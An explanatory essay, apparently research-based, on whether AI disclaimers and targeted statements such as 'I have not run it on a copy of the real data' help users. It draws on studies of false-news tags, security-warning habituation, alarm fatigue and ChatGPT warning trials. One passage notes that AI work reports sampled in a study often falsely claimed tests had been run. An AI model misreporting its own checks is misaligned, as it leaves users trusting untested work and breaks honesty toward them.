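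If the assistant flags a fraction *f* of its untested scripts, a developer who trusts scripts without a notice loses 1,480 − 900*f* minutes. This falls below the footer's 1,000 minutes once *f* passes about 53%, and at the same point the wary developer can stop checking scripts without a notice. The threshold depends on the invented rates and would be higher if each fault took up more time. The developer can't see *f*, because a script without a notice looks the same whether the assistant flags all of its untested scripts or almost none, so much depends on what people assume when they see no notice.

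### The implied truth effect

The best evidence on this comes from research on false news. After the 2016 American election, Facebook began attaching the words "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers" to some false stories. Fact-checkers can't keep up with everything people post, so most false stories carried no tag. In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) asked whether readers would take a missing tag as a sign that a story had passed a check.

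In one model of fact-checking, a perfectly rational reader who sees no warning on a headline should believe it somewhat more, because fact-checkers have flagged some of the false ones. This holds whatever the reader initially believes about the headline, the chance that fact-checkers looked at it, and how often they make mistakes. Likewise, a reader who sees no notice on one of the half-flagged scripts should lower the estimated chance of a fault from 7.4% to 5.2%, but lowering it to 2% would be a mistake.

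In their first experiment, 5,271 Americans rated 12 true and 12 false headlines. Some participants saw the "Disputed" tag on half of the false headlines. On a scale from 0 to 1, the tag lowered the perceived accuracy of the headlines that carried it by about 0.03 and raised that of untagged headlines, both true and false, by about 0.01. When the researchers asked some participants what a missing tag meant, 21.5% answered that somebody had checked and verified the headline.

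These effects are tiny, and the tag was easy to overlook. In the second experiment, the label was the word "FALSE" stamped in red across the picture, and 1,568 people said whether they would consider sharing each story. With no stamps, they would consider sharing 29.8% of the false headlines. With stamps on three quarters of the false headlines, the figure fell to 16.1% for the stamped ones but rose to 36.2% for the unstamped ones.

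Pennycook and colleagues estimate that warnings would increase the overall spread of false news if fewer than about a third of false headlines carried one. In their second experiment, sharing fell by 13.7 percentage points for false headlines stamped with a warning and rose by 6.4 points for unstamped ones, so the two effects balance when 6.4 / (6.4 + 13.7), or about 32%, of false headlines are stamped. The researchers add that people might read less into a missing warning if they believed that most headlines go unchecked.

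At least some of this was reasonable inference rather than gullibility. The instructions in the second experiment told participants that fact-checkers had examined 75% of the headlines, and that unchecked headlines and true ones would both appear without a stamp. Of the 20 unstamped headlines each person saw, 16 were true, compared with half of the headlines overall, so participants were right to trust the unstamped ones more. The four false headlines among them gained credibility as a result. An untested script gains credibility in the same way when the assistant fails to flag it.

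### Tests with AI labels

Several research groups have since looked for the same effect with labels on AI-generated images. Their results are mixed, and the effect is usually small when it appears.

Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, report an experiment from April 2025 with 877 Instagram users in Germany. Each participant saw 12 posts, six of them with AI-generated or AI-altered images, and judged whether the events pictured had happened. In two of the three groups, three of the six AI images carried a label, either "AI-generated" or "Misleading". Each label lowered an image's perceived authenticity by about 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the perceived authenticity of unlabelled images rose by about 0.02.

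Among the unlabelled images, authentic photographs rose by 0.024, which was a correct inference by participants. AI images that had escaped a label rose by only 0.011, which could have been chance. The experiment therefore did not establish the harmful part of the effect, though Pawelczyk and colleagues caution that their sample was too small to distinguish the two increases with confidence.

Larger studies don't settle the matter. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports two experiments, with 11,044 people in total, in which partial labelling made unlabelled content seem more authentic. *It Works When It Works*, which also used political images, found only limited evidence of this effect.

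In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) showed 24 social media posts to 1,354 people in the United States and the European Union. The posts combined true and false claims with AI-generated and human-made images. One group saw no labels, one saw a label on every AI image, and one saw labels that were sometimes wrong. The labels concerned only where the image came from, and a false claim can accompany a human-made photograph as easily as an AI-generated image.

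The participants still treated the label as a judgment on whether the claim was true. With labels, they were better at rejecting false claims that came with AI images (84.9% correct, against 82.1% without labels), but they were also more likely to reject true claims with AI images and to believe false claims with ordinary photographs. Overall, the labels left them slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones. Höltervennhoff and colleagues suggest that people may have trusted the platform to label everything false, or that the labels drew their attention away from older kinds of deception, such as real photographs taken out of context. They also note that Altay and Gilardi found no such spillover to unlabeled content when they tested AI labels on headlines, so the effect may depend on the medium.

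If this carries over to assistants, even accurate statements can mislead about whatever they don't cover. "I have not run it on a copy of the real data" is true and specific. But a developer may reasonably assume, especially if the statement sounds candid, that the assistant would have mentioned any other missing checks, and so conclude that someone has tested how to undo the migration if it fails halfway.

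None of these experiments involved an assistant reporting on its own work, and the effect could well be stronger there. Readers can easily realize that fact-checkers don't have time to examine every story on Facebook. But a coding assistant has a log of everything it ran, so a developer has more reason to expect it to flag all untested code, and to wrongly assume that unflagged code was tested. This is a guess, but it would be easy to test by giving developers a set of scripts, flagging some of the untested ones, and recording which of the others they run.

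### Why silence ought to be bad news

Economists have a contrary argument, called *unravelling*, that a rational reader should treat silence as the worst possible news, and that this will eventually force everyone to speak. It goes back to Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981).

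Suppose five companies sell coding assistants. One company's assistant routinely makes five of the relevant checks, another's makes four, and so on down to one. The companies can prove these numbers at no cost, and buyers pay more for an assistant the more checks they expect it to make. If all five companies keep quiet, buyers expect the average, which is three, so the company with five checks can charge more by publishing its number. Once it does, the average for the other four is 2.5, so the company with four checks publishes too. The average for the remaining three is two, so the company with three checks publishes, and then the company with two does, because buyers would otherwise expect 1.5. The last company gains nothing by publishing, because buyers can already infer from its silence that its assistant makes only one check.

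If this worked, nobody would need to require disclosure, and a developer could read a script with no mention of a test as an untested script. But it works only if disclosure takes little money or effort, the claims can be verified, buyers know that the seller has the information, and buyers keep drawing the sceptical conclusion at each step. The sequence starts because the top seller fears being taken for average, and it stalls if buyers go on giving silent sellers the benefit of the doubt.

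Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested the argument in a laboratory game. A sender learned private information and could disclose it to a receiver or withhold it. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, as the theory predicts when senders expect to benefit from withholding. Withholding did benefit them, because many receivers were not sceptical enough about what they hadn't been told. The senders had guessed fairly accurately how the receivers would respond.

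In the game described in the 2015 working paper *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, senders' reports of quality were verifiable, so receivers had no need to worry about lies. Senders still disclosed less often than theory predicts, which the paper attributes to receivers' mistaken inferences. A column on VoxEU, an economics website, concludes that policymakers "should help customers to understand the sound of silence."

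Jin and colleagues add the qualification that receivers were too trusting in the absence of repeated feedback. People who quickly find out what was withheld may learn to distrust silence. Users of an AI assistant seldom get such quick, clear feedback. A developer may discover a bad migration weeks later, when a parcel goes to the wrong address, and by then is unlikely to remember whether the message that came with the script mentioned a rehearsal.

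The theory's other conditions don't hold for an assistant either. The developer often can't verify a claim about a test without opening the log, and the claim may be false, as it was in many of the work reports that Yang and colleagues sampled. So there is little reason to expect users to learn from competition alone that a test the assistant doesn't mention wasn't run.

### Stating what was checked as well as what was not

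The headline experiments and the disclosure game involve opposite conventions about what to announce. Facebook's fact-checkers flagged problem headlines, so the unflagged ones looked more credible. In the laboratory game, senders disclosed good news, and many receivers failed to treat silence as a bad sign. If an assistant mentions only the checks it did not do, the developer can take silence to mean that a check was done, as she did when she lost 1,030 minutes. If it mentions only the checks it completed, she has to be more sceptical of silence than those receivers were.

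The obvious remedy is to label both the items that failed a check and the items that passed. Pennycook and colleagues tried this in their second experiment with a third group, who saw "FALSE" on three quarters of the false headlines and "TRUE" on three quarters of the true ones, so any headline without a stamp had to be unchecked. Participants would have shared 26.9% of the unstamped false headlines, compared with 36.2% with only "FALSE" stamps and 29.8% with no stamps. The share who believed somebody had verified the unstamped headlines fell from 38.3% to 16.0%.

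If the assistant still reports on only half of its 100 scripts, but now reports on tested and untested ones alike, it attaches "not run on realistic data" to 15 of the untested scripts and "run on realistic data, passed" to 35 of the tested ones. The 50 scripts without a notice are then 35 tested and 15 untested, the same mixture as the original 100, with the same 7.4% chance of a fault. The developer can therefore no longer infer anything from a missing notice. If each missed fault loses her 200 minutes, she checks the 15 flagged scripts and the 50 without a notice, and accepts the 35 that passed. She expects to lose 790 minutes: 150 checking the flagged scripts, 500 checking those without a notice, and 140 to faults in the scripts she accepts. This is well above the 580 minutes she would lose with complete flagging, but less than she would lose with either the footer or the one-sided flags.

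| What the assistant attaches | How the developer reads silence | Minutes lost if a fault costs 100 | Minutes lost if a fault costs 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same disclaimer on all 100 scripts | (No silence to read) | 740 | 1,000 |
| A statement on half of the untested scripts | As "tested" | 590 | 1,030 |
| A statement on half of the untested scripts | As "perhaps untested" | 590 | 1,000 |
| A statement on half of the scripts of each kind | As "unknown" | 590 | 790 |
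| A statement on every untested script | As "tested", correctly | 440 | 580 |

If the assistant flagged every untested script, the developer could work out which ones had been tested, and statements about those would add nothing. Reporting both tested and untested scripts guards against missed flags. It also helps with the problem in Höltervennhoff and colleagues' experiment, where people took a label about one thing as a judgment of another. If the assistant names the checks it made, the developer is less likely to assume it made others. "All unit tests pass. I have not run it on a copy of the real data" already does this, and adding whether anyone had tried undoing the migration would make it stronger.

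Höltervennhoff and colleagues recommend exploring ways to certify authentic content in addition to marking AI-generated content. They cite YouTube, which displays "Captured with a camera" on a video when its signed metadata confirms that it was recorded with one.

Reporting both has drawbacks. In the headline experiment, people also became less willing to share true stories that carried no stamp. They would have shared 35.2% of them, compared with about 40% when there were no stamps at all. Similarly, the developer spends 500 minutes on scripts that carry no statement, though most of them are fine. A wrong positive statement is also riskier than a missing one. If an untested script is marked "run on realistic data, passed", she won't check it, whereas if someone forgets to mark a tested script, she only does a needless check. The statement also has to name the test, because "tested" alone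 isn't enough.

### What a constant notice can still do

The developer can learn something about the assistant from a blanket disclaimer, but not which scripts to check. Learning about the assistant matters most for someone who has just started using it.

Suppose each fault wastes 200 minutes and a newcomer assumes that only 1% of the scripts are faulty. She checks nothing, since 1% is below her 5% threshold, and loses 7.4 × 200 = 1,480 minutes. If a notice convinced her that the true figure was 7.4%, she would check everything and lose 1,000 minutes. The notice would save her 480 minutes, even though it contained no information about which scripts the assistant had tested.

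A notice can change a reader's mind only if she learns something new from it. "AI can make mistakes" wouldn't change her mind, because it is true whether the fault rate is 1% or 7.4%. She would learn the approximate rate from "About seven in every hundred scripts from this assistant contain a fault", so that notice would change her mind even if it appeared unchanged under every script.

*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) supports the distinction with an experiment on 2,610 people. Some participants chatted under a permanent banner with a *sycophantic* chatbot, meaning one that tended to flatter its users and agree with them. A banner that disclosed only that the chatbot was an AI did not significantly change how participants saw it, presumably because they already knew. Banners that disclosed the sycophancy lowered participants' opinion of the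 chatbot, including of its objectivity, but had little effect on how far its advice swayed them. All of the banners were permanent, so the difference came from how much new information they gave.

A constant notice can also explain how to interpret a missing flag. The conditional footer, "Do not assume that this assistant has tested anything unless it says so", would stop the developer from treating the 85 unflagged scripts as tested. With half of the untested scripts flagged, this would save her only 30 minutes. If the assistant flagged just 3 of the 30 untested scripts, the footer would save her 390 minutes, because treating the unflagged scripts as tested would take her 1,390 minutes and checking everything would take 1,000. But she has to take in the notice and remember it when she sees an unflagged script. In the headline experiment, 38.3% of participants still assumed that an unstamped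 headline had been verified, although the instructions had stated that it might be unchecked.

The developer needs to see the notice only once or twice to learn either lesson. After she has adjusted her view of the assistant, further copies give her no new information, even before she stops noticing them.

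## How people stop heeding repeated warnings

The arithmetic about the 100 scripts assumed that the developer reads every notice and acts on it when that is worthwhile. People don't keep this up for long when warnings are frequent. This decline is usually called warning fatigue, but the term covers at least three mechanisms.

With *habituation*, the developer no longer notices the warning. With *learned distrust*, she notices it but discounts it because earlier warnings were false alarms. With *overload*, she notices it and believes it, but has too many warnings to act on. In all three cases, an observer would see only that the developer does nothing, but the remedies differ. A new design may regain the attention of someone who has stopped noticing warnings, but it won't persuade someone who has good reason to expect a false alarm or give an overworked person more time.

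### Habituation to security warnings

The best evidence on habituation to on-screen messages comes from a group at Brigham Young University that includes Bonnie Anderson, Anthony Vance, Brock Kirwan and Jeffrey Jenkins. They study security warnings, such as a browser's message that a website may be dangerous. They draw on a theory that the brain forms a model of a stimulus at the first encounter, unconsciously compares later stimuli with that model, and suppresses its response when they match. The theory predicts that the response will weaken with repetition and recover, at least partly, after a period without the stimulus.

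People's response to a repeated warning can weaken almost at once. Schneier (2015), in *How We Become Habituated to Security Warnings on Computers*, quotes the summary of a brain-imaging study that found a large drop in activity in the visual processing centres after the second exposure to a warning.

In *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues scanned the brains of 15 people and tracked their eyes at the same time each day over a five-day working week. Each day the participants saw 40 different warnings four times each, mixed with pictures of ordinary software, and rated how severe each warning was. Half of the warnings always looked the same, and the other half were *polymorphic*, meaning their appearance changed from one showing to the next. They might gain a symbol or a red background, jiggle, or grow larger.

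Activity in the brain's visual areas fell as a warning recurred within a day. The eye tracker recorded 9.1 *fixations* (points where the eyes come to rest) per warning on the first day and 7.35 on the fifth. Within a day, the count fell by about 0.31 each time an unchanging warning was repeated, and by about 0.20 for a polymorphic warning, whose appearance changed. Changing the appearance therefore slowed habituation by about a third but didn't stop it.

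Attention partly recovered overnight. People fixated on a warning 0.37 more times on average at its first showing each day than at its last showing the day before, a small effect (0.23 standard deviations). Fixations fell by about 0.76 over the four showings in a day, so roughly half of the day's decline was reversed overnight. Attention to the polymorphic warnings recovered no more than attention to the others. In the brain scans, recovery was significant on most days but not on the fifth.

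Seeing 160 warnings a day in a scanner isn't normal, and 15 people is a small sample, though Vance and colleagues chose that number after a pilot study found a large effect. Looking less at a warning also doesn't necessarily mean disobeying it. A reader may need fewer glances because she already knows what it says.

### Three weeks in an app store

In a second experiment, Vance and colleagues measured what people did. They built an app store for Android phones and asked students to download, try out and rank three apps from it every weekday for three weeks. Before each download, the store listed the permissions the app would get. The researchers told the students to reject any app if its permissions included charging purchases to their credit card, deleting their photos, recording from the microphone at any time or selling their browsing data, and tested them on these four permissions beforehand.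 They also pretended that they had no connection with the store and couldn't vouch for its apps.

The analysis covers the 102 students who completed at least seven days. They saw fewer than five permission warnings a day on average, and about a third of the warnings listed one of the four forbidden permissions. At first the students rejected 87% of the risky apps. After three weeks, those whose warnings always looked the same rejected 55%, and those whose warnings kept changing in appearance rejected 76%.

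Each warning had only a tiny effect. In the researchers' statistical model, every unchanging warning a student had already seen lowered the odds of rejecting the next risky app by about 2.7%. A student saw about 71 warnings over the three weeks, and

0.973⁷¹ ≈ 0.14,

so odds that began at about eight to one in favour of rejection ended near even. A break of a day or more roughly doubled the odds, though the estimate is imprecise.

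These results raise doubts about targeted statements as well as blanket disclaimers. The "unchanging" warnings kept the same design, but the permissions they listed differed from app to app, so each warning told the student something specific about the app she was about to install. Even so, after three weeks the students who saw these warnings were installing nearly half of the apps that the researchers had told them to reject. If a coding assistant ends every message with a line beginning "I have not run", users could similarly become less likely to heed it, however accurate the rest of the line is.

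Habituation may not be the whole explanation. A student who installed a risky app and came to no harm could have begun to distrust the warnings, thinking them exaggerated. The polymorphic design helps separate the two mechanisms, because a red background doesn't make an app more dangerous. The 21-point gap between the groups therefore probably comes from a difference in attention. The 11-point fall among students with polymorphic warnings could come from either habituation or distrust.

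A company could also change the appearance of its "AI can make mistakes" notice each time it is shown. This might get users to look at the notice again, but they would still learn nothing about the answer above it. Changing a notice's appearance makes sense only if the notice is worth reading.

### How routine messages dull the response to rare ones

A warning can lose its effect before anyone has seen it, because habituation to one stimulus carries over to others that resemble it. This is called *generalisation*. Most software has a consistent look, so people who dismiss routine messages all day may also dismiss a rare and serious one.

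In *The Fog of Warnings*, Vance, Eargle and colleagues recruited 600 people online to sort pictures of Batman into cartoons and photographs. After each picture, a small box in the style of the Firefox browser showed their score, and they had to click "continue". At some point a security message appeared instead, apparently from a website the task had loaded. Some participants saw it after their first picture, before any score boxes, and others after their fifteenth, when they had dismissed 14.

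Two of the four security messages looked much like the score box. One asked for the user's location, and about 25% of the people who saw it at the start clicked through it, compared with about 46% of those who had first dismissed 14 score boxes. The other asked to install a browser extension, and its click-through rate rose from about 25% to 39%, though this result only just passed a lenient statistical test. The rates did not change significantly for the two messages that looked different, which asked whether to save a program or open a spreadsheet containing macros (small embedded programs).

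To test whether people were just getting tired, the researchers showed another group a picture of a yellow duck. People responded to the duck about as fast after 14 score boxes as at the start, so tiredness and a general habit of dismissing things are both unlikely explanations. It is also uncertain whether the messages' appearance explains the result, because the four messages also differed in what they asked, and so few people clicked through the message about saving a program that the experiment could have missed a real change. The whole task also took about five minutes.

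A later paper with the same main title, *The Fog of Warnings* (2025), reports similar results from two field experiments and a brain-imaging experiment on generalisation. It finds that designers can reduce the problem by making warnings look different from routine notifications or require a different response. It also suggests that generalisation may occur even when people can consciously tell the two apart.

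People may also ignore a targeted statement from an AI assistant if it resembles the blanket disclaimer. "I have not run it on a copy of the real data" would be easy to miss in small grey type beside "AI can make mistakes". It might be almost as easy to miss in the last line of a message if the assistant usually ends with an offer of further help, which users learn to skip. Keeping the footer as a precaution could therefore do harm by teaching people to ignore the place where the useful statement will appear. Nobody seems to have tested this with AI notices, but an experiment by Bravo-Lillo and colleagues, as described by Vance and colleagues, gives some reason for concern. After people had dismissed the same dialog box many times in quick succession, only 14% of them immediately noticed that its text had changed.

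### Distrust after false alarms

People can stop heeding even a warning they clearly notice if it is often wrong, which researchers call the *cry-wolf effect*. In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) sounded cockpit alarms while 138 students did a demanding coordination task. The alarms were genuine 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. About 90% of the students answered a share of alarms close to the share that were genuine, a pattern called *probability matching*. The rest answered all of the alarms or none.

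Matching may look like a sensible compromise, but it does worse than either extreme when nothing distinguishes the genuine alarms from the false ones. Suppose that 75% are genuine. Someone who answers every alarm is right 75% of the time. Someone who answers a random 75% of them is right

0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 ≈ 0.63

of the time, because she ignores some genuine alarms and answers some false ones. If only 25% are genuine, ignoring all of them is right 75% of the time, and matching is again right only 63% of the time.

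This assumes that missing an emergency is no worse than responding needlessly. If missing one is ten times as bad, a person should answer every alarm even when three quarters of them are false. Someone who answers only a quarter of the alarms, to match the share that are genuine, would ignore three quarters of the genuine ones.

People are less likely to ignore unreliable alarms when they can check them before deciding. *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) reports four experiments in which 256 people did several tasks at once, including quality control with the help of an alarm. The share of genuine alarms ranged from 10% to 90%. In the experiment where participants couldn't check the alarms, most left a substantial number unanswered when half or fewer were genuine. This cry-wolf effect was much smaller when participants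 could check an alarm against the underlying data, even if checking took more effort, but adding another task did affect the result.

Evidence for the cry-wolf effect is less clear outside the laboratory. For example, researchers disagree about whether false tornado warnings make people less likely to take shelter the next time. The findings may conflict partly because people who hear a tornado siren can often check the warning by looking at the sky or turning on the news, as the participants with access to the underlying data could check theirs.

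The effect could weaken even an accurate targeted statement. In the earlier example, 20% of the untested scripts were faulty, so when the developer follows up the statement "I have not run it on a copy of the real data", she finds nothing wrong four times out of five. The statement is true each time, but if she treats it as an alarm about faults, it is right less often than the least reliable alarm that Bliss and colleagues tested. She may start to ignore it, even though each check was still worth making given the costs in that example. However, she can tell from the statement which test is missing, whereas "AI can make mistakes" gives her nothing specific to check.

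### Why good alarms are mostly false

The share of alarms that are genuine is the alarm's *positive predictive value*:

positive predictive value = hits / (hits + false alarms).

An alarm's positive predictive value, the share of its alarms that are real, depends on how common the danger is as well as on how good the alarm is, and it can be very low when the danger is rare. Imagine a hospital monitor that sounds in 99% of emergencies and 5% of ordinary readings. If one reading in 200 is an emergency, then 20,000 readings include 100 emergencies, and the monitor catches 99 of them. It also sounds for 995 of the 19,900 ordinary readings. Its positive predictive value is therefore 99 / 1,094, or about 9%. Although the monitor is excellent by most standards, a nurse who responded to alarms only as often as they had proved real would answer about one in eleven.

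A blanket disclaimer is like an alarm that never stops, because it appears under every answer, whether faulty or sound. Its positive predictive value is therefore the proportion of answers that are faulty, which is 7.4% for the developer's scripts. As models improve, this proportion falls, and users have less reason to respond to the disclaimer.

### Compliance and reliance

An alarm can influence people both when it sounds and when it is silent. Alarm researchers, following Meyer, use *compliance* for acting when the alarm sounds and *reliance* for not acting when it is silent. A developer complies with targeted statements if she checks the scripts that carry one, and relies on them if she doesn't check the others.

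According to Meyer, false alarms make people less likely to act when an alarm sounds (compliance), because they learn that it may mean nothing. When an alarm misses dangers, people learn that its silence may mean nothing either, and become less likely to assume they are safe when it is silent (reliance). Manzey and colleagues report that several experiments support this division, but that in others false alarms reduced reliance as well as compliance. People may judge an alarm that is often wrong to be unreliable altogether.

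The disagreement matters for how freely an assistant should flag its work. A false alarm would be saying that it had not run a script when its log shows that it had, and a miss would be failing to flag an untested script. If Meyer is right, an assistant that flags a script whenever its log is unclear will make the developer less responsive to flags but won't change how she treats unflagged scripts. If the contrary experiments are right, the excess flags will also make her doubt unflagged scripts, and she will lose some of the time she was supposed to save by not checking them.

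The developer also finds out about one error sooner than the other. She knows a check was needless as soon as she finishes it, but she may discover a missed fault only weeks later, or never connect it with the missing notice. She would then learn to ignore flags well before she learned to distrust their absence, which is the wrong order if the assistant often fails to flag its untested work. This is a prediction based on how she gets feedback, and the alarm experiments didn't test it.

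### Overload

Someone who notices and believes every warning may still be unable to act on them all. If a nurse hears 200 alarms in a twelve-hour shift and needs two minutes to deal with each, answering all of them would take 400 minutes, more than half the shift. She also has to give patients their medicine, so she has to leave some alarms unanswered, even if she notices every one and all are genuine. This fits the experiments by Manzey and colleagues, in which extra work changed how people used the chance to check alarms.

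Doctors have a similar problem with software that warns them when two prescribed drugs may interact. They often override the warnings, but an override isn't always a mistake. A doctor may know that the patient has taken both drugs for years, or may already have arranged the blood tests that the combination calls for. A high override rate alone therefore doesn't show whether doctors have stopped reading the warnings, read them and judged them irrelevant, or run out of time.

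One remedy is to sort alerts into tiers, so that only the most dangerous combinations interrupt the doctor and the rest appear at the side of the screen, where they become much more like a footer. Another is to filter out the alerts that seldom matter. Both reduce the number of interruptions, but they depend on somebody judging correctly which alerts are serious.

An assistant that listed every check it hadn't made could overload the developer in the same way. Her 100 scripts would come with several hundred true statements, most of them about unlikely problems, and she would have to work out for herself which ones mattered.

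### Warnings that people do heed

Some of the largest datasets show that people do heed many warnings. In spring and early summer 2013, the makers of Chrome and Firefox recorded how people responded to about 25 million security warnings. These were real warnings that appeared during browsing, and the users had agreed to share data. Firefox users clicked through only 7% of warnings about malware (harmful software) and 9% of warnings about phishing, in which a fake website tries to steal passwords. Chrome users clicked through 23% and 18%. Almuhimedi, Felt and colleagues also found that users clicked through a fifth of Chrome's malware warnings on average, in *Your Reputation Precedes You*.

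People heeded warnings less often when the browser could not confirm a website's identity. They clicked through 33% of these warnings in Firefox and 70% in Chrome. Many of these warnings are in effect false alarms, caused by a badly configured website rather than an attack. Within Chrome, users clicked through the most common kind most often (82% of the time) and most quickly. That is equally consistent with habituation and with people having learned that this kind of warning rarely matters.

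Design also affected whether people heeded warnings. When Google redesigned Chrome's identity warning so that the safe choice stood out, the share of users who heeded it rose from 37% to 62%. Extra detail behind a link did much less, because users clicked the earlier warning's "Help me understand" button in only 1.6% of cases. Notices like Google's medical one, which users see only after they click "Show more", may have the same problem.

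The malware warnings that people heeded resembled targeted statements. They appeared only when the browser had found a problem, and they concerned the particular site the user was about to visit. But they also filled the window and blocked the user from reaching the site, which a sentence at the end of a chatbot's message doesn't do. The browser data can't show how much of the effect came from the warnings being specific and how much from their blocking the user.

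### How far the comparison with AI goes

A chatbot's footer doesn't interrupt users or require a click. In most of the experiments above, people had to respond to the warning by rating it, dismissing it or cancelling a download. A chatbot user can read a hundred answers without looking at the footer. Users may therefore stop noticing it sooner than they would a security warning, or they may never have paid it much attention. Disregard is also harder to measure when no response is required. A browser can record clicks, but to find out whether users heed "please check important information", a researcher has to observe whether they check.

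The research on false alarms applies least well to the footer, because no event can prove the footer false. When a fire alarm sounds and there is no fire, people in the building learn that the alarm was wrong. But "AI can make mistakes" is still true when the answer above it is correct, so users may come to find the footer irrelevant without catching the company in an error.

Users can discover that a targeted statement is wrong. If the assistant says that it didn't run a script and the log shows that it did, the developer may trust its next statement less. This makes distrust a bigger danger for targeted statements than for blanket disclaimers. Users probably habituate more to blanket disclaimers, because those appear far more often and never vary.

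No published study appears to have tracked how the same people respond to AI disclaimers over several weeks. Single-session experiments can't fill this gap, because they can miss differences that emerge later. In the app store experiment, both groups of students initially rejected 87% of the risky apps, so stopping after the first day would have suggested that the warning's design made no difference.

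## Experiments on general AI disclaimers

Experiments on AI disclaimers seem to contradict one another partly because they measure different responses. If the developer reads "AI can make mistakes" under the migration script, she might doubt the script but use it anyway because she has no time to test it. She might instead test it and miss the fault, or discard it untested.

In their review, Blanchard and colleagues separate three outcomes. *Scepticism* is recognising that an answer may be wrong or may need checking. *Verification* is checking the answer against another source, which a user can attempt without finding the error. *Reliance* is whether the answer affects the user's decision, which is broader than the alarm researchers' use of the word. A user can be sceptical without verifying anything, and can reject an answer without finding anything wrong with it.

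Blanchard and colleagues conclude that general warnings are among the easiest measures for an organisation to adopt, but have the weakest and most mixed effects of those they reviewed. This conclusion rests on little evidence, since only three of the 18 studies in their table tested a general warning. One of the three found a benefit. All 18 studies examine reliance, but only six examine verification and two scepticism.

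### A warning for medical students

In *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026) tested the wording that ChatGPT's users see. They gave 186 fourth-year medical students three written cases, each with two possible diagnoses. After choosing a diagnosis, each student read feedback, attributed to ChatGPT, that explained why the other diagnosis was correct, and could then change their answer. Some students, chosen at random, also saw a prominent notice that read "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info."

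Students changed their diagnosis 15.3% of the time without the notice and 15.9% of the time with it. The odds of a change were 9% higher with the notice (odds ratio 1.09), though an effective notice should have lowered them. The 95% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, ran from 0.46 to 2.59. With a starting rate of 15.3%, this corresponds to a rate between about 8% and about 32% with the notice. The trial therefore found no sign that the notice worked, but the notice could still have halved the rate or doubled it.

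One reason for the result may be that there was little reliance to reduce. Researchers who study advice often measure its influence by the *weight of advice*:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer).

The measure of advice-taking is 0 if a person ignores the advice and 1 if she adopts it completely. The students' average was 0.15, compared with 0.30 in earlier research. Students had only two diagnoses to choose from, so they had to either ignore the advice or adopt it, and the average is therefore the share of answers that changed. Kıyak and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT's credibility was already so low that further cautions had little effect. If students reject the advice 85% of the time anyway, a warning can only affect the other 15%. In those cases, the medical explanation itself may have persuaded them, and a reminder that ChatGPT is fallible wouldn't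 refute it.

The trial also can't show whether the warning improved *appropriate reliance*, which means following the AI when it is right and not when it is wrong. Kıyak and colleagues deliberately made the cases ambiguous by including signs of both diagnoses, so there is no way to tell from the case whether a student who changed her answer was gullible or sensibly open-minded. If the warning had cut changes from 15% to 5%, that still would not have shown whether it helped the students.

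One result suggests that the warning made students think harder. Among those who kept their diagnosis, 60% of the warned students explained why they disagreed with ChatGPT, compared with 51% of the others (p = .059). If the warning had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur about 6% of the time, which is just above the 5% threshold researchers usually use for statistical significance.

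### A request to verify

An experiment must include both good and bad advice to show whether a disclaimer helps people tell them apart. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) gave 400 people recruited online both kinds. Each person answered two difficult reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test, and estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two glass jars. They answered each question alone, then read advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o and answered again, with a small bonus for correct answers. The advice on the LSAT questions was right half the time.

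One group saw only the advice. A second saw the same advice followed by a fixed disclaimer that began "Remember to verify this information and adapt it to your specific problem". A third saw the advice with highlighting that showed the model's uncertainty. Words or parts of words were red if the model had given them a probability below about 37% when generating them, and pink if the probability was between about 37% and 61%. The fourth group read an argument that supported one of the options without naming it, so they had to work out which one it was.

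Bo and colleagues counted only the cases where a person's first answer differed from the advice, because when the two agree, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the advice. They then calculated how often people followed advice that would have improved their answer and how often they followed advice that wouldn't. Dividing the first rate by the second gives the *appropriate reliance ratio*. A ratio of 1 means people followed good and bad advice equally often.

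| What people saw with the LSAT questions | Followed helpful advice | Followed unhelpful advice | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice alone | 66% | 56% | 1.17 |
| Advice and a request to verify | 71% | 44% | 1.62 |
| Advice with uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 1.35 |
| An argument without the answer | 58% | 37% | 1.54 |

Of the three interventions, only the request to verify improved the ratio significantly (p = .04). All three groups followed less bad advice than people who saw the advice alone, but the groups given the other two interventions also followed less good advice. The groups rank the same by the difference between the rates of following good and bad advice, so the result isn't an artifact of the ratio, which can be high for people who follow almost no advice of either kind. The difference was 27 percentage points with the request, 10 without any intervention, and in between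 for the other two groups.

Unlike the fixed disclaimer, highlighting indicates where the model was unsure, but the probability of a word is a poor guide to whether a claim is true. A model may assign similar probabilities to two synonyms in a correct sentence, or a high probability to every word of a false one. This may help explain the result for highlighting. Bo and colleagues suspect that people found the colours hard to interpret. People who saw highlighting also rated the advice as less accurate and less helpful, and said it gave them less confidence.

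This experiment deserves at least as much weight as the one on medical students because it had more participants, a preregistered analysis plan, and LSAT questions with correct answers. But p = .04 is weak evidence when researchers make many comparisons. For the LSAT task alone, Bo and colleagues compared three interventions with the plain advice on this ratio, and a standard correction for three comparisons would require a p-value below about .017. They hadn't planned a correction, and they acknowledge that one could change which results count as significant.

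Each person also answered only two questions per task, the same two for everyone, so something peculiar to either question could have influenced the result. Excluding the cases of agreement leaves about 170 decisions in each group. The groups' final accuracy on the LSAT questions did not differ significantly.

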